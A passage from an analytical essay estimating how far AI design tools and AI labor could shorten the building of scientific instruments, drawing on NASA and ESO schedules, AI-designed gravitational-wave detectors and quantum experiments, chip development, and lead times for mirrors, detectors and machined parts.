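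Starting with the instrument also carries a risk that the simulation did not include, because the instrument may be ready before a spacecraft is available. NASA selected TEMPO, a spectrometer that measures air pollution over North America, in 2012 and planned to fly it on a commercial communications satellite. SpaceWar reported a plan to hold the critical design review in June 2015, complete the instrument in 2017 and launch it by 2021. The agency accepted the finished instrument in December 2018 and, as NASA (2018) announced, left it in storage until it could choose a host satellite.

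According to the National Academies' *Lessons Learned in the Implementation of NASA's Earth Venture Class* (2022), NASA decided to wait until TEMPO was complete before asking satellite companies for bids, partly because the instrument's development was uncertain. Trouble finding a suitable host satellite then delayed the mission by nearly four years. TEMPO launched on April 7, 2023, according to its builder, BAE Systems. If the critical design review took place as planned, building and testing took about 42 months, and the instrument then spent 52 months waiting for a satellite, being fitted to it and waiting for launch.

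A second air-pollution instrument, MAIA, was finished and had a contract for a spacecraft, but the spacecraft failed its critical design review in June 2021. ECOSTRESS, which measures the temperature of plants, had a place reserved on the International Space Station from the beginning. It launched in June 2018, a little over four years after selection, even though NASA tightened the instrument's mass and power limits during that time.

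### Newer data and commercial instruments

Most of the missions in the 2011 study launched between about 1999 and 2010, so it gives little evidence about whether instrument development has become faster since. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has a model that estimates the cost and schedule of instruments from data on those that have already flown. A presentation by JPL (2023) describes a new edition, but only the version for government employees includes the full set of adjusted data.

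NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center is running a study that could eventually give a better answer. It is designed to follow each instrument from concept study through delivery to commissioning, a longer period than the 2011 study covered (Robbins, Schmidt and White, 2020). Data collection began in 2020. *NICS (NASA Instrument Capabilities Study) Instrument Schedule and Cost Study*, by Robbins and Schmidt, reports preliminary findings about management, such as the benefit of giving each instrument a deputy project manager, but no average durations yet.

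GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) reports delays for whole projects. Only two of the 18 projects in development reported new delays over the past year, totaling two months. Together, the 18 projects had accumulated 14 years of delay, an average of about nine months each. That looks better than the older record, but these projects are unfinished and could be delayed further.

GAO also uses a different baseline. NASA commits to a schedule only at the end of preliminary design, so GAO does not count slippage before then. The uncounted slippage is probably small. Joumier's team found that the average NASA mission was planned to take 49.6 months at the start of preliminary design (Phase B) and 51.7 months at the preliminary design review, but took 64.1. About two of the 14.5 months of growth came before the review.

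Commercial laboratory instruments take much less time to develop. Around 2004, a manager at PerkinElmer, a large maker of analytical instruments, told Allen, a writer for *Chemistry World*, that development typically took six to 24 months. Adding a touch screen to an old product could take a few months, while a new technology could take years.

Much of the difference comes from when the count begins. If an idea needed feasibility research, that could take up to 12 months before PerkinElmer decided to develop it. The company would consider about 200 ideas at a time, take up to half of them seriously, work in earnest on perhaps ten, and put two or three into development. By then it had rejected most of the ideas that might have run into trouble. One manager's recollection from 20 years ago is weak evidence for a whole industry, though, and nobody seems to have published a comparable survey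 of the instruments that university laboratories build for themselves.

### Time outside the records

The figures above start and stop at different events:

| Instruments | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 2011 study | Preliminary design | Delivery to the spacecraft | 43 months on average |
| ESO, four consortium projects | Kick-off, after the concept phase | PAE, before shipping | 80 months on average |
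| US, 8-meter telescopes | Conceptual design | Commissioning | At least 72 months |
| PerkinElmer | Decision to develop | Completed development | Typically 6 to 24 months |

The NASA and ESO records leave out the early concept work and the wait for approval, which together took more than five years for FORS1.

An instrument still isn't ready to use when it is delivered. NASA's missions took 64 months on average from the start of Phase B to launch, and its instruments took 43 months to delivery. The averages come from different samples, but they suggest that engineers spent roughly 21 months fitting instruments to spacecraft, testing the result and preparing for launch. The 20 months before the CDR make up 47 percent of the timeline to delivery, but only 31 percent of the timeline to launch. Neither timeline includes calibration in orbit or the time until outside scientists trust the data.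 Colless and colleagues say that a science-ready instrument takes "significantly longer" than PAE, but they don't give an average.

Cancelled projects are missing too. Joumier's team chose missions that had reached launch and had not failed. ESO's review covered projects that had been delivered to Paranal, so it omits PRIMA, an earlier instrument for combining light from several telescopes, which failed and was cancelled by ESO. The review also left instruments still under construction for a later exercise. If any of them started at the same time as the four consortium projects, 6.7 years is too short an average for the instruments ESO began in those years.

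## Conceptual design, simulation and approval

The NASA and ESO records leave out the years in which an instrument exists only as an idea. From the first idea until a review approves the detailed design, people think and simulate, prototype the parts they are unsure about, and wait for money, staff and decisions. AI design tools mainly speed up the thinking and simulating, so the time they save depends on how much of this period that work takes up.

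Decisions seem to have determined how long FORS1 took to reach a contract. ESO approved the VLT 17 months after the working group's report of July 1986 and chose the instruments 26 months later. The contract followed 22 months after that. Bernard Delabre drew up the conceptual design during this period, but nothing in the published dates suggests that ESO was ever waiting for it.

Prototypes, by contrast, take time because designers have to wait for a test to finish. A prototype is a trial version of one part, made to answer a question that calculation cannot settle. For example, faster designers might have asked for Schott's early casting tests for large telescope mirrors sooner, but the glass would have needed just as long to cool.

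The months of a past project can be sorted by what ended each period. If a period ended with a finished calculation, it was thinking time. A test result points to prototyping, and a signature or a new hire points to waiting. Projects seldom record what ended each period, so the estimate for each category will often be a range.

### How a computer searches for a design

The physicist Mario Krenn began designing experiments by computer as a student in Vienna, after he and his research group had failed to find an arrangement of their equipment that would show the quantum effect they wanted. He described each component mathematically and wrote a program to try combinations. According to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, the programming took a few hours, and he had a proposed solution the next day.

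A search of this kind needs four ingredients:

1. A general layout with adjustable parts. For the flame spectrometer, this could be the slit, the two mirrors and the grating, with the focal length and the groove spacing left open.
2. A simulator, which calculates how the instrument would perform at any setting.
3. A score, which reduces that performance to one number. The spectrometer might gain points for well-separated lines and lose points if it is too long for the laboratory's table.
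4. An optimizer, which changes the settings, checks the new score, keeps the improvements and repeats.

Increasing the spectrometer's focal length from 300 to 400 millimeters, for example, would widen the gap between two neighboring lines from 0.036 to 0.048 millimeters. The score would keep improving as the focal length increased, until the penalty outweighed the gain.

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) applied the method to a far larger instrument, the gravitational-wave detector. Gravitational waves are ripples in space sent out by events such as black-hole mergers. Each of LIGO's two American detectors bounces laser light along two four-kilometer arms and compares the returning beams. A passing wave changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton (Quanta Magazine, *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments.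 But They Work*).

Each mirror in a design can be included or left out, so the number of possible designs grows quickly. Ten optical elements allow more than 100 million arrangements, far too many to simulate one by one. Krenn and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with more parts than the design needs. Their layout is a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter (a partly transparent mirror) or a one-way optical device in the middle and four mirrors around it. The optimizer can effectively remove a mirror by making it almost perfectly transparent. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, including distances, reflectivities, mirror masses and laser powers. By changing them smoothly, the computer can move from one arrangement to a completely different one.

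The simulator was Finesse, a program that gravitational-wave physicists already used. For each design it calculates S(f), the smallest fractional change in length that the detector could pick out of its own noise at frequency f. The score adds this up over 100 frequencies:

L = log S(f₁) + log S(f₂) + … + log S(f₁₀₀) + penalties

A lower L means a better detector. When the team used fewer frequencies, the search produced useless designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly the tested frequencies.

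The penalties rose steeply if too much light passed through a mirror or reached the light sensor. The settings also had limits. No light path could be longer than four kilometers, hanging mirrors had to weigh between 10 grams and 200 kilograms, and every optical element had to lose at least five millionths of the light. The team based these limits on Voyager, a next-generation design for LIGO, so that the results would be feasible to build.

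The optimizer kept a pool of thousands of designs, which were random at first. It worked on 1,000 at a time, picking good ones more often than bad ones. It changed their settings slightly at random, then adjusted them to lower the score. Other programs removed parts that made no difference. The score barely changed for long stretches, then dropped suddenly when the search found a new technique. The computation took about 1.5 million CPU-hours in total, or about 62 days on 1,000 processor cores.

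To make the comparison fair, the team also had the computer tune more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each frequency band. A new design counted as a success only if it beat the tuned Voyager, so it needed a better layout, not just better settings.

| Target | Band (Hz) | Designs that beat tuned Voyager | Largest gain over tuned Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
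| All-purpose detector | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Mergers of the earliest black holes | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 | 9.0 |

Krenn and colleagues usually report 50 designs, but their counts for the four targets add up to 59. In the lowest band, much of the gain over the original Voyager apparently came from retuning it, which is a more ordinary kind of optimization than inventing a layout.

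These are peak gains, and the averages over a band can be much lower. The best supernova design improved sensitivity by a factor of 1.6 on average, and the best design for neutron-star mergers by 4.1. A detector 4.1 times as sensitive can detect mergers 4.1 times as far away, and because volume grows with the cube of distance, it could observe almost 70 times as many.

### Faster simulators and broader searches

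Most of the computing time went into running Finesse. To improve a design, the optimizer has to know how the score responds to each setting, and Finesse cannot supply that directly. The computer has to run the whole simulation again with each setting slightly changed. For a layout with 169 settings, at about 1.2 seconds per run, a single step takes

170 × 1.2 = 204 seconds.

One remedy is a *surrogate*, a neural network that imitates the simulator. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, trained one on a million random detectors, fewer than 5 percent of which stayed within the power limits. They used the network to optimize 200,000 designs, checked a million intermediate and final versions with Finesse, and retrained the network on the results. They did this for five rounds. The table shows how long each method took to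 reach two levels of sensitivity, of which 10⁻²² is the better:

| Settings | Finesse alone, to 10⁻²⁰ | With surrogate, to 10⁻²⁰ | Finesse alone, to 10⁻²² | With surrogate, to 10⁻²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 h 10 min | 54 min | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 12 min |
| 85 | 6 h 5 min | 1 h 50 min | 90 h 13 min | 4 h 19 min |
| 169 | 32 h 15 min | 3 h 24 min | Not within 5 days | 7 h 23 min |

The speed-up factor for the easier target grows from 1.3 with 29 settings to 9.5 with 169. For the harder target, it is about 21 with 85 settings. Part of the speed-up comes from the eleven graphics processors that the surrogate method used on top of the 256 processor cores both methods had. In the smallest layout, running Finesse for five days produced a better detector than the surrogate did. The team had fixed the choice and arrangement of parts in advance. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues say they would need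 other components and layouts to match the best existing detectors, and all their results come from simulations.

The other remedy is to write a *differentiable* simulator, which calculates the effect of every setting along with the result. The extra calculation typically takes only a few times as much computation as one ordinary run, so a step with 169 settings could require about 40 times less. That figure is a rough estimate, not a benchmark result.

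*ESQUERANTO* (Armezzani, Jaouni and colleagues, 2026) lists several differentiable simulators, including Differometor for gravitational-wave detectors. The paper's own program does more to widen the search than to speed it up. Earlier quantum-optics programs tracked the number of photons but mostly ignored the shape of the beam. A lens changes that shape, which can make photons harder or easier to tell apart and so affect how they interfere. The new program simulates both photon number and beam shape, so a search can find experiments that depend on the combination. Armezzani and colleagues tried it on six simulated applications.

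Some design choices, such as whether a mirror is silicon or glass, cannot vary smoothly, however good the simulator. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) therefore combines differentiable simulation with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and learns from their scores.

AI can also propose changes to existing instruments. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) describes an AI agent that suggests new shapes and materials for particle detectors, tests them with quick approximations, and fully simulates only the promising ones. On historical detectors, its suggestions agreed with upgrades that physicists had already prioritized. This is reassuring, but a new design that worked would be a stronger result.

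Simulation takes especially long in particle physics. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) reports that a full simulation of one event takes one to ten seconds, and that a thorough analysis may need a billion events or more. At one second each, a billion events would take a single processor core 32 years. Neural networks can generate such events 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast, though physicists still have to check that the generated events have the right statistics.

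All these programs look for one instrument or experiment at a time. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write a short program that generates a family of experiments, for four, six, eight and more photons. Calculating what a setup produces is much easier than finding a setup that produces a given result, so the team generated 56 million random programs, calculated what each would produce, and trained the model to work backward from the result to the program. Preparing the data took about 50,000 CPU-hours.

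They then gave the model the first three members of each of 20 families that interest physicists, and had it write programs for four hours per family on one graphics processor. It solved six of the 20, including two that had no previously known general solution. In another six, the programs were right for the three given examples but wrong beyond them, and in the remaining eight they failed on the examples too.

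This method has no single speed-up factor, because the time an ordinary search takes grows rapidly with each added photon, whereas a correct program gives the next setup with almost no extra computation. A readable program also saves researchers time by showing which building blocks repeat. In the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Krenn says that his group often needed days or weeks to understand earlier AI designs, if it managed to at all. The results so far are calculations, and the team did not build any of the new setups.

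*Nature* published a review of the field on September 2, 2026. According to the University of Vienna's summary, AI can now propose experiments in various areas of physics that give more precise results than those people have designed. This shows that the searches find good ideas, but not how much sooner anyone gets to use the instruments.

### From a faster search to an earlier instrument

If a surrogate had made the search by Krenn and colleagues ten times as fast, it would have taken six days on 1,000 cores instead of 62, saving eight weeks. LIGO took 21 years from the start of construction in 1994 to its first detection of a gravitational wave in 2015. The saving is less than 1 percent of that time, which doesn't include the design work before 1994.

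The comparison slightly understates the value of the search, because people had tried for decades without finding these layouts. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that LIGO could have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive all along if the AI's ideas had been available when it was built. Those ideas would have improved the instrument without shortening the project, and they might have lengthened it, since some of the designs call for parts that are difficult to make or control. Most of the designs use a separate laser for each arm, and keeping two lasers in step precisely enough might be too difficult with current technology. Krenn and colleagues suggest splitting the light of a single laser instead.

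People also have to understand a design before they will commit to a large project based on it. According to Quanta Magazine, the first results were so complicated that the researchers had to simplify them, and they then spent months working out why one of the designs was so effective. That design sent the light around an extra three-kilometer ring, apparently using a noise-reduction principle that Russian theorists had described decades earlier. Better AI could shorten this kind of analysis, as the readable programs of Arlt and colleagues already do for simpler experiments.

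A harder limit is that a search can only guard against problems that are in the score. *ADAPT for Science* (2026), which uses a team of AI agents to search for gravitational-wave detectors, scores each design by

H(f) = √[N² + (4 × 10⁻⁹ A)² + (10⁻⁸ f F)²] / D.

Here N is the quantum noise, D is the response to a gravitational wave, and A and F are the responses to small fluctuations in the laser's brightness and frequency. The formula leaves out the random motion of atoms in the mirror coatings and the shaking of the ground, so a design could perform terribly on either and still get an excellent score.

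Krenn and colleagues ran into this problem with thermal noise. Their main comparisons covered quantum noise and laser noise. When they calculated thermal noise for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short light paths between small mirrors, so they raised the minimum length from 10 centimeters to 5 meters and ran the optimization again. The all-purpose design still needs better mirror coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies. Other researchers have demonstrated improved coatings, but someone would have to develop them for this use by making and measuring samples.

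Thermal noise was a known problem with a known formula. The flame spectrometer's reflection from the camera window and the moonlight that scattered off parts of the first Pan-STARRS telescope were also ordinary physics that a simulator could have included, but people found each problem in the hardware. More AI labor would let a team simulate many more such effects before building anything. I expect this would catch some problems, but it could not catch those caused by effects that no human or AI had thought to include.

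*Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025) points out that a gravitational-wave detector must also work despite manufacturing errors. Krenn and colleagues tested three of their designs by changing every setting at random by up to about a thousandth, then readjusting whatever an operator could adjust, such as the laser power. The readjustment could correct most single errors, but a few parts would need very careful manufacture. With all the settings off at once, the detectors lost some sensitivity, though not an unreasonable amount. Future searches could include this test in the score from the beginning. This would probably save more time than a faster optimizer, because a tolerance problem found in simulation delays the work by hours, while one found on the test bench can delay it by months.

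A layout is still far from a set of engineering drawings. The software behind the *Co-design* study simulates a detector at a "macro level of detail". *Toward the End-to-End Optimization of Particle Physics Instruments with Differentiable Programming* (2022) notes that the program physicists use to calculate a whole detector's noise is not enough to optimize a single subsystem. That requires more detailed simulators and separate mechanical, optical and electronic designs. The layouts by Krenn and colleagues do not specify how to hang the mirrors, cool them or control all the light paths.

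The step from layout to hardware is shorter for small experiments. In October 2022, *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* included a new way to entangle two photons that have no common source. Entangled particles share a single quantum state, so measurements on them are linked even when they are far apart. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he was at first convinced the design had to be wrong. Wang, Hou and colleagues built it and reported in December 2024, in *Entangling independent particles by path identity*, that it worked.

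The design calls for four photon sources whose light paths are impossible to tell apart. Wang and colleagues had to work out how to build this. They sent two laser beams through one crystal twice, moved mirrors until the photons arrived at the same moment, and added a second crystal to undo a sideways shift in the beams. The result scored 0.868 on a scale where 1 means exactly the intended quantum state. A more demanding version, which detects one photon fewer, scored 0.614. Both scores were high enough to prove entanglement.

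Twenty-six months passed between the two papers, but how long the experiment took to build is unknown because nobody has said when the work in Nanjing began. It may have started late and gone quickly. The example shows that an AI design can work in practice when a laboratory can assemble it on a table from crystals, mirrors and detectors, but building a detector with kilometers of vacuum pipe would be a very different project.

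AI is also starting to do the detailed work that these searches leave out. In one of six case studies in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), physicists at the University of Maryland and their AI agents started with a published concept for a microwave waveguide, which carries microwaves to a sample. They turned it into a design that met the laboratory's constraints and was ready for fabrication. Other AI-designed components have already been fabricated. Most of the drawing and checking happens in the months between concept and final design review, so if agents can do the same for whole instruments, they could shorten that period far more than a faster search would.

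### Staff, money and reviews

NASA's Instrument Capability Study of 2008, a forerunner of the one now under way at Goddard, examined why instruments ran into trouble. It identified problems with staffing, overly optimistic estimates and changes from outside the project, while a lack of good instrument layouts was not the main concern.

AI labor could help most by relieving staff shortages, which can delay a project by more time than the work itself takes. Suppose three projects each need two months of work from the same optical engineer, starting today. If the engineer takes them one at a time, the third project waits four months and gets its design after six. If AI could do the engineer's work for all three projects at once, the third would get its design four months sooner, even if the AI worked no faster than a person.

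Staff numbers also limit how many projects ESO can support, because its engineers have to work with every outside consortium that builds an instrument for Paranal. Some of the extra effort that Colless and colleagues recorded was probably diverted from other instruments. AI could do some of this work, such as checking a consortium's drawings against the telescope's connections. It could not replace a technician in Chile who has to look at the actual connector, or a manager who has to decide which project comes first.

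Project teams have also complained about ESO's reviews. AI could prepare the paperwork for a review and check it for contradictions. Reviews also involve engineering, such as fixing the technical problems that kept HARMONI's preliminary design review open for about a year. If AI had found those problems before the meeting, or helped the team fix them afterward, it could have saved a good part of that year. The saving can't be estimated more precisely because nobody has published how much of the year went into redesign and how much into waiting for answers.

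People would still need time to decide whether to approve a design. Grosso and colleagues point out that the choice of what a detector records is largely irreversible, because no later analysis can recover information that the detector never captured. Reviewers have good reason to be slow when a mistake would last for decades. Approval could even take longer if documents became easier to produce and teams sent reviewers many more pages.

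Changes from outside are harder to plan for. After ESO changed its plans for UVES in 1994, settling the final requirements took two years. With AI, a team could probably redo the optical design for each new set of requirements within days, but this would have saved little time if ESO's astronomers and managers spent most of those two years deciding what they wanted from the instrument. The same problem arises with AI searches. Krenn and colleagues say their method needs a well-defined goal, and agreeing on the goal is a large part of the work for an instrument that hundreds of astronomers will share.

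An optimistic estimate makes an instrument late compared with its plan, but does not by itself make it take longer. It can delay the work, though, if the money runs out early and the project has to slow down or stop until it gets more. An AI system could easily compare a new plan with the records of earlier instruments, but people have been able to do that since at least 2011, when Ringler and colleagues published their averages. A better forecast will not be enough as long as a team that honestly asks for 43 months may lose the competition to one that promises 32.

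Short-term funding also causes delays. Smee and Hill compare instrument groups at American universities, which depend heavily on temporary grants, with European consortia built around permanently funded institutes. If one grant ends before the next begins, a university group may lose its engineers and have to hire and train new ones. AI labor needs no salary between grants, so a group could keep its ability to design, and perhaps a record of how it built the last instrument. It would still lose its machinists and test engineers, and AI would not make the next grant arrive sooner.

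More design labor might also leave more designs waiting for funding. If AI had worked out ten times as many ideas in detail for PerkinElmer, the company would presumably have picked better ones, but it could still have afforded to develop only two or three.

The FORS1 dates give a rough upper limit on the time AI could save before approval. It took 98 months to get from the working group's report to the final design review. If the design work after the contract had taken no time, that would have saved 33 months, or 34 percent. AI could also have saved part of the 22 months before the contract, which included some design work for the bids, so the upper limit is between 34 and 56 percent. The real saving would be lower, because people would still have had to hold the reviews and compare the bids. The other 43 months passed while ESO was deciding whether to build the telescopes and which instruments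 to put on them.

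## Making and buying the components

Once reviewers approve a design, much of the schedule depends on glassmakers, chip factories, machine shops and lens coaters. For the NASA instruments in the 2011 study, more than half of the development time came after the critical design review, but the study doesn't separate waiting for parts from assembling them. Estimating how much time AI could save here requires breaking down the lead time of each part.

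A lead time has up to four components. *Queueing* is the time an order waits before anyone starts on it. *Processing* is the time a person, machine or furnace spends on the part. *Inspection* is the time spent measuring the part against its drawing, and *remaking* is the time added if the part fails inspection.

Suppose the base plate of the flame spectrometer waits 18 working days in the workshop's queue (Q), then spends two days on the milling machine (P) and one on the measuring table (I). One plate in five fails inspection, so the failure rate r is 0.2, and the workshop starts again with a new plate at the back of the queue. The average lead time is

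L = (Q + P + I) / (1 − r) = (18 + 2 + 1) / 0.8 ≈ 26 days.

| Change | Average lead time in days |
|---|---|
| None | 26.3 |
| Mill this plate twice as fast | 25.0 |
| Halve the failure rate | 23.3 |
| Let replacement plates skip the queue | 21.8 |
| Halve the queue | 15.0 |

Better design mostly lowers the failure rate. A designer can loosen a tolerance that doesn't matter, or move a hole to where the cutter can reach it. Fabricant advises instrument builders to learn how a machine shop makes parts, and says machinists are usually happy to criticize a drawing. AI could give some of that criticism before the order goes out. If this halved the failures, it would save about three days here, while moving the order nearer the front of the queue could save more than a week.

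### Machined and printed parts

A two-day job can easily wait 18 days, because workshops try to keep expensive machines busy. In the simplest model of a queue, jobs of varying length arrive at random and one machine takes them in order. The average time from order to finished part is then

T = P / (1 − u),

where u is the fraction of the time the machine is busy. At 90 percent, a two-day job takes 20 days, and at 70 percent it takes less than seven. Real workshops have several machines and a manager who moves urgent jobs forward, so the numbers will differ, but waiting times rise steeply in any workshop that is close to full.

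AI designers could therefore lengthen the wait for parts. If they sent 5 percent more work to the workshop that was 90 percent busy, the average turnaround for everyone's parts would rise from 20 days to 36. If automation instead halved the machine time of every job, the machine would be busy only 45 percent of the time and the average turnaround would fall to under two days. This would save about 18 days, compared with about a day from milling one plate faster, though the workshop would probably take on other work to fill the idle hours.

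A project can also avoid the queue by having its own machinists. The instrument group at McDonald Observatory in Texas has four on its permanent staff. Smee and Hill think there is no substitute for skilled in-house machinists when a part is critical, because the mounts for lenses and mirrors have to be so precise.

3D printing helps most with trial parts. Fabricant recommends it for testing ideas, since a designer can print a plastic bracket overnight and check the next morning whether a screwdriver can reach the screws. Metal parts take longer. A printer that deposits 20 cubic centimeters an hour needs 25 hours for a 500-cubic-centimeter bracket. The bracket may then need heat treatment to relieve stress, and a machinist usually has to mill the surfaces that locate the optics, so it still has to wait in the queue for the milling machine.

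### Large mirrors

For a large telescope mirror, the processing itself takes years. In October 2023, the University of Arizona cast the last of seven main mirrors for the Giant Magellan Telescope, each 8.4 meters across. A rotating furnace heated nearly 20 tons of glass to 1,165 °C, and the spin gave the molten surface roughly its final curve. The plan allowed about four years for the whole process, including about three months for the glass to cool and about two years to polish it. Between cooling and polishing, workers have to wash the mold out of the hollow glass, finish the back and attach the supports.

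The cooling time is a physical limit. If glass cools too fast, the outside shrinks before the inside does, which leaves stress that can crack or distort the mirror. For a flat plate that loses heat from both faces, the difference in temperature between the middle and the surface is about

ΔT = R h² / (8α),

where R is the cooling rate, h the thickness and α the rate at which heat spreads through the glass, about 6 × 10⁻⁷ square meters per second. If the maker tolerates a difference of one degree, a plate 20 centimeters thick can cool by about ten degrees a day, so cooling by 500 degrees takes seven weeks. A plate half as thick can cool four times as fast and needs only 12 days.

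AI can't change how fast heat diffuses through glass, but a designer can shorten the cooling time by making the glass thinner. The Arizona mirrors are honeycombs with thin walls, which is one reason such large pieces of glass can cool in three months. This kind of improvement has to be designed before the mirror is cast.

Polishing has a similar limit. The depth of glass removed per hour is roughly proportional to the tool's pressure times its speed, but pressing harder bends and warms the mirror, so the tool no longer removes the right amount in the right places. Near the end, polishers remove a few millionths of a millimeter, measure the surface, and go back to the spots that are still too high.

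Measuring a mirror can take longer than polishing it. If each round takes two days of polishing and three days of washing the mirror, letting its temperature even out and measuring it, 40 rounds take 200 days. A tool that removed glass twice as fast would save 40 days. Software that predicted more accurately how much glass each round would remove, so that 30 rounds were enough, would save 50 days. AI could plausibly help with that prediction, because the prediction is calculated from measurements the polishers already make.

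Skipping measurements is a bad way to save time. The main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit with a very smooth surface of the wrong shape, because its makers trusted an incorrectly assembled measuring device and dismissed other tests that gave conflicting results.

A smaller mirror isn't necessarily faster to polish. *SPICA* (Ferlet, Geis and colleagues, 2010), a study of a Japanese-led infrared space telescope with a 3.5-meter mirror, allowed at least 24 months for polishing, about as long as for one of the 8.4-meter mirrors in Arizona. The telescope was to work at less than six degrees above absolute zero, and a mirror changes shape slightly as it cools. Makers of such mirrors have to measure them cold, warm them, polish in the opposite of the error they found, and cool them again. Nobody tested the schedule, because SPICA's partners dropped the project in 2020.

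The first mirror of a kind takes longest. Arizona's mirror laboratory took seven years to make the first Giant Magellan mirror, from casting in 2005 to completion in 2012, while the plan for the last one is four years. The first mirror's curve is lopsided because it forms one side of a much larger surface, and the laboratory had to develop new ways to measure it. Pan-STARRS also lost time on its first telescope because it had to invent an alignment method. Working out a measurement method is partly desk work, so AI might have saved more time on the first Giant Magellan mirror than it could on the last.

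The Extremely Large Telescope needs 798 mirror segments, each about 1.4 meters across. The glassmaker Schott cast the first segments in January 2018, and the first polished batch left for Chile in December 2023. The French polisher Safran Reosc has built a production line meant to finish about one segment a day.

A factory can finish one segment a day even if each takes a year from casting to shipping, as long as about 365 are in progress at once (the daily output times the lead time). A second production line would double the output, but each segment would still take a year. That would help the telescope, which needs hundreds of segments, but not a laboratory that needs one. A good part of the first batch's six years also went into setting up and qualifying the factory, work that doesn't have to be repeated for later segments.

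### Detectors and custom chips

Factories make chips and most light detectors on *wafers*, thin disks of silicon or another semiconductor. They deposit a film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted parts, and repeat the cycle, for hundreds of steps in all. A run usually takes around three months, and the most advanced chips take longer. The designers hand over their finished files at *tape-out*, the chip industry's nearest equivalent to a final design review.

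Some of the best evidence on AI and chip schedules comes from Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom for running AI models. It goes through the same sequence of design, wafers and tests as a scientific detector does. OpenAI (2026) announced that the partners went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and that its own models sped up parts of the work. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the usual development time for an advanced chip at 18 to 24 months.

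That suggests a saving of nine to 15 months, but the starting date matters here too. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024, which would shrink the saving to between two and eight months if the usual figure also starts with hiring. Their dates put the tape-out in about the fall of 2025:

| Date | What happened or should happen |
|---|---|
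| Mid-2024 | OpenAI hires the first members of the team |
| About fall 2025 | Tape-out |
| June 2026 | Engineering samples run AI models in the laboratory |
| August 2026 | Tests continue to qualify the chip for production |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to start using the chip in data centers |
| 2027 | OpenAI expects larger numbers |

The last row comes from Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). The time from tape-out to the planned start of use is about 14 months, longer than the nine months of design. In its announcement, OpenAI describes those nine months as "from design to production", but production had only begun at that point.

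AI contributed substantially to the quick design. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits it with exploring alternatives, shortening rounds of verification and improving the arithmetic circuits, which OpenAI described in more detail that November. Techtime also lists Broadcom's experience and its close cooperation with OpenAI as reasons for the speed, while Shan and colleagues mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very good team.

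AI also saved some time after the first chips came back. With the help of a coding agent, the team got three AI models that weren't in the original plan running well on Jalapeño within two months. A scientific detector needs similar work on its control software, and AI could do much of that work while the wafers are still in the factory.

Large detectors have a problem that small chips mostly avoid. If flaws fall at random on a wafer, the *yield*, the share of chips without any, is

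Y = e^(−A D),

where A is the area of the chip and D the number of flaws per unit area. With one flaw per 20 square centimeters, about 95 percent of one-square-centimeter chips are perfect. For a detector six centimeters on a side, the figure drops to about 17 percent. A run of ten such detectors would then produce no perfect one about one time in six, and the buyer would have to wait months for another run. Astronomers can accept a few bad pixels, so actual yields are better than this, but a fault that ruins a whole detector still costs the same wait.

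Then someone has to test the detectors. Many work only in a vacuum at low temperature, so each test includes time for pumping and cooling. Fabricant warns that static electricity or a wrong voltage can damage them. Because detectors are expensive, fragile and slow to arrive, he suggests that groups without a detector specialist consider buying a complete system from a firm that has one. New detector types are riskier still. He has seen several instrument projects fail painfully because their teams underestimated a new technology, most often a promising detector that was "almost there".

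### When only one firm can make the part

Some waits for components have mostly commercial causes. Astronomers want advanced parts in large sizes and small numbers, and most companies find such orders unattractive. Teledyne, which already had a monopoly on one type of infrared detector, bought two of the main makers of visible-light detectors, e2v and DALSA. DALSA's announcement that it would stop taking commercial orders nearly put one of its customers, the detector company STA, out of business. By the time of Smee and Hill's 2021 update, STA could still place orders with DALSA and had obtained a few prototype batches from another factory.

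The supply of *volume phase holographic gratings* is even more fragile. These gratings split light with a pattern recorded inside a thin transparent layer, and most modern spectrographs of moderate resolution use them. Only Kaiser Optical Systems made large ones that were good enough, and even those distorted the light. Kaiser wouldn't pay to fix this, because astronomers' orders didn't earn enough to justify it. It later stopped accepting custom orders.

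That left one commercial supplier in the United States, Wasatch Photonics, and a laboratory at the University of North Carolina with one technician and one active project. Smee and Hill knew of possibly one other maker in the world, a small group in Italy. They describe making the gratings as a craft that takes years to learn and is hard to recover once the experts have gone. AI could help record what those experts know, but only before they retire, and much of the skill may be in how they handle the material.

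The time needed to coat a lens depends on both the deposition process and access to a vacuum chamber. A machine has to deposit the layers one after another, and the deposition rate sets a minimum time. Few chambers can hold large lenses, and astronomers compete for them with defense contractors, so a lens might wait months for a coating that takes days to apply.

Catalog parts can be late too. Fabricant says quoted delivery times may be inaccurate, and may be quite long for items that sell in small numbers. If the maker of a custom part has to rework it or start again, the buyer can't recover the lost months through the contract.

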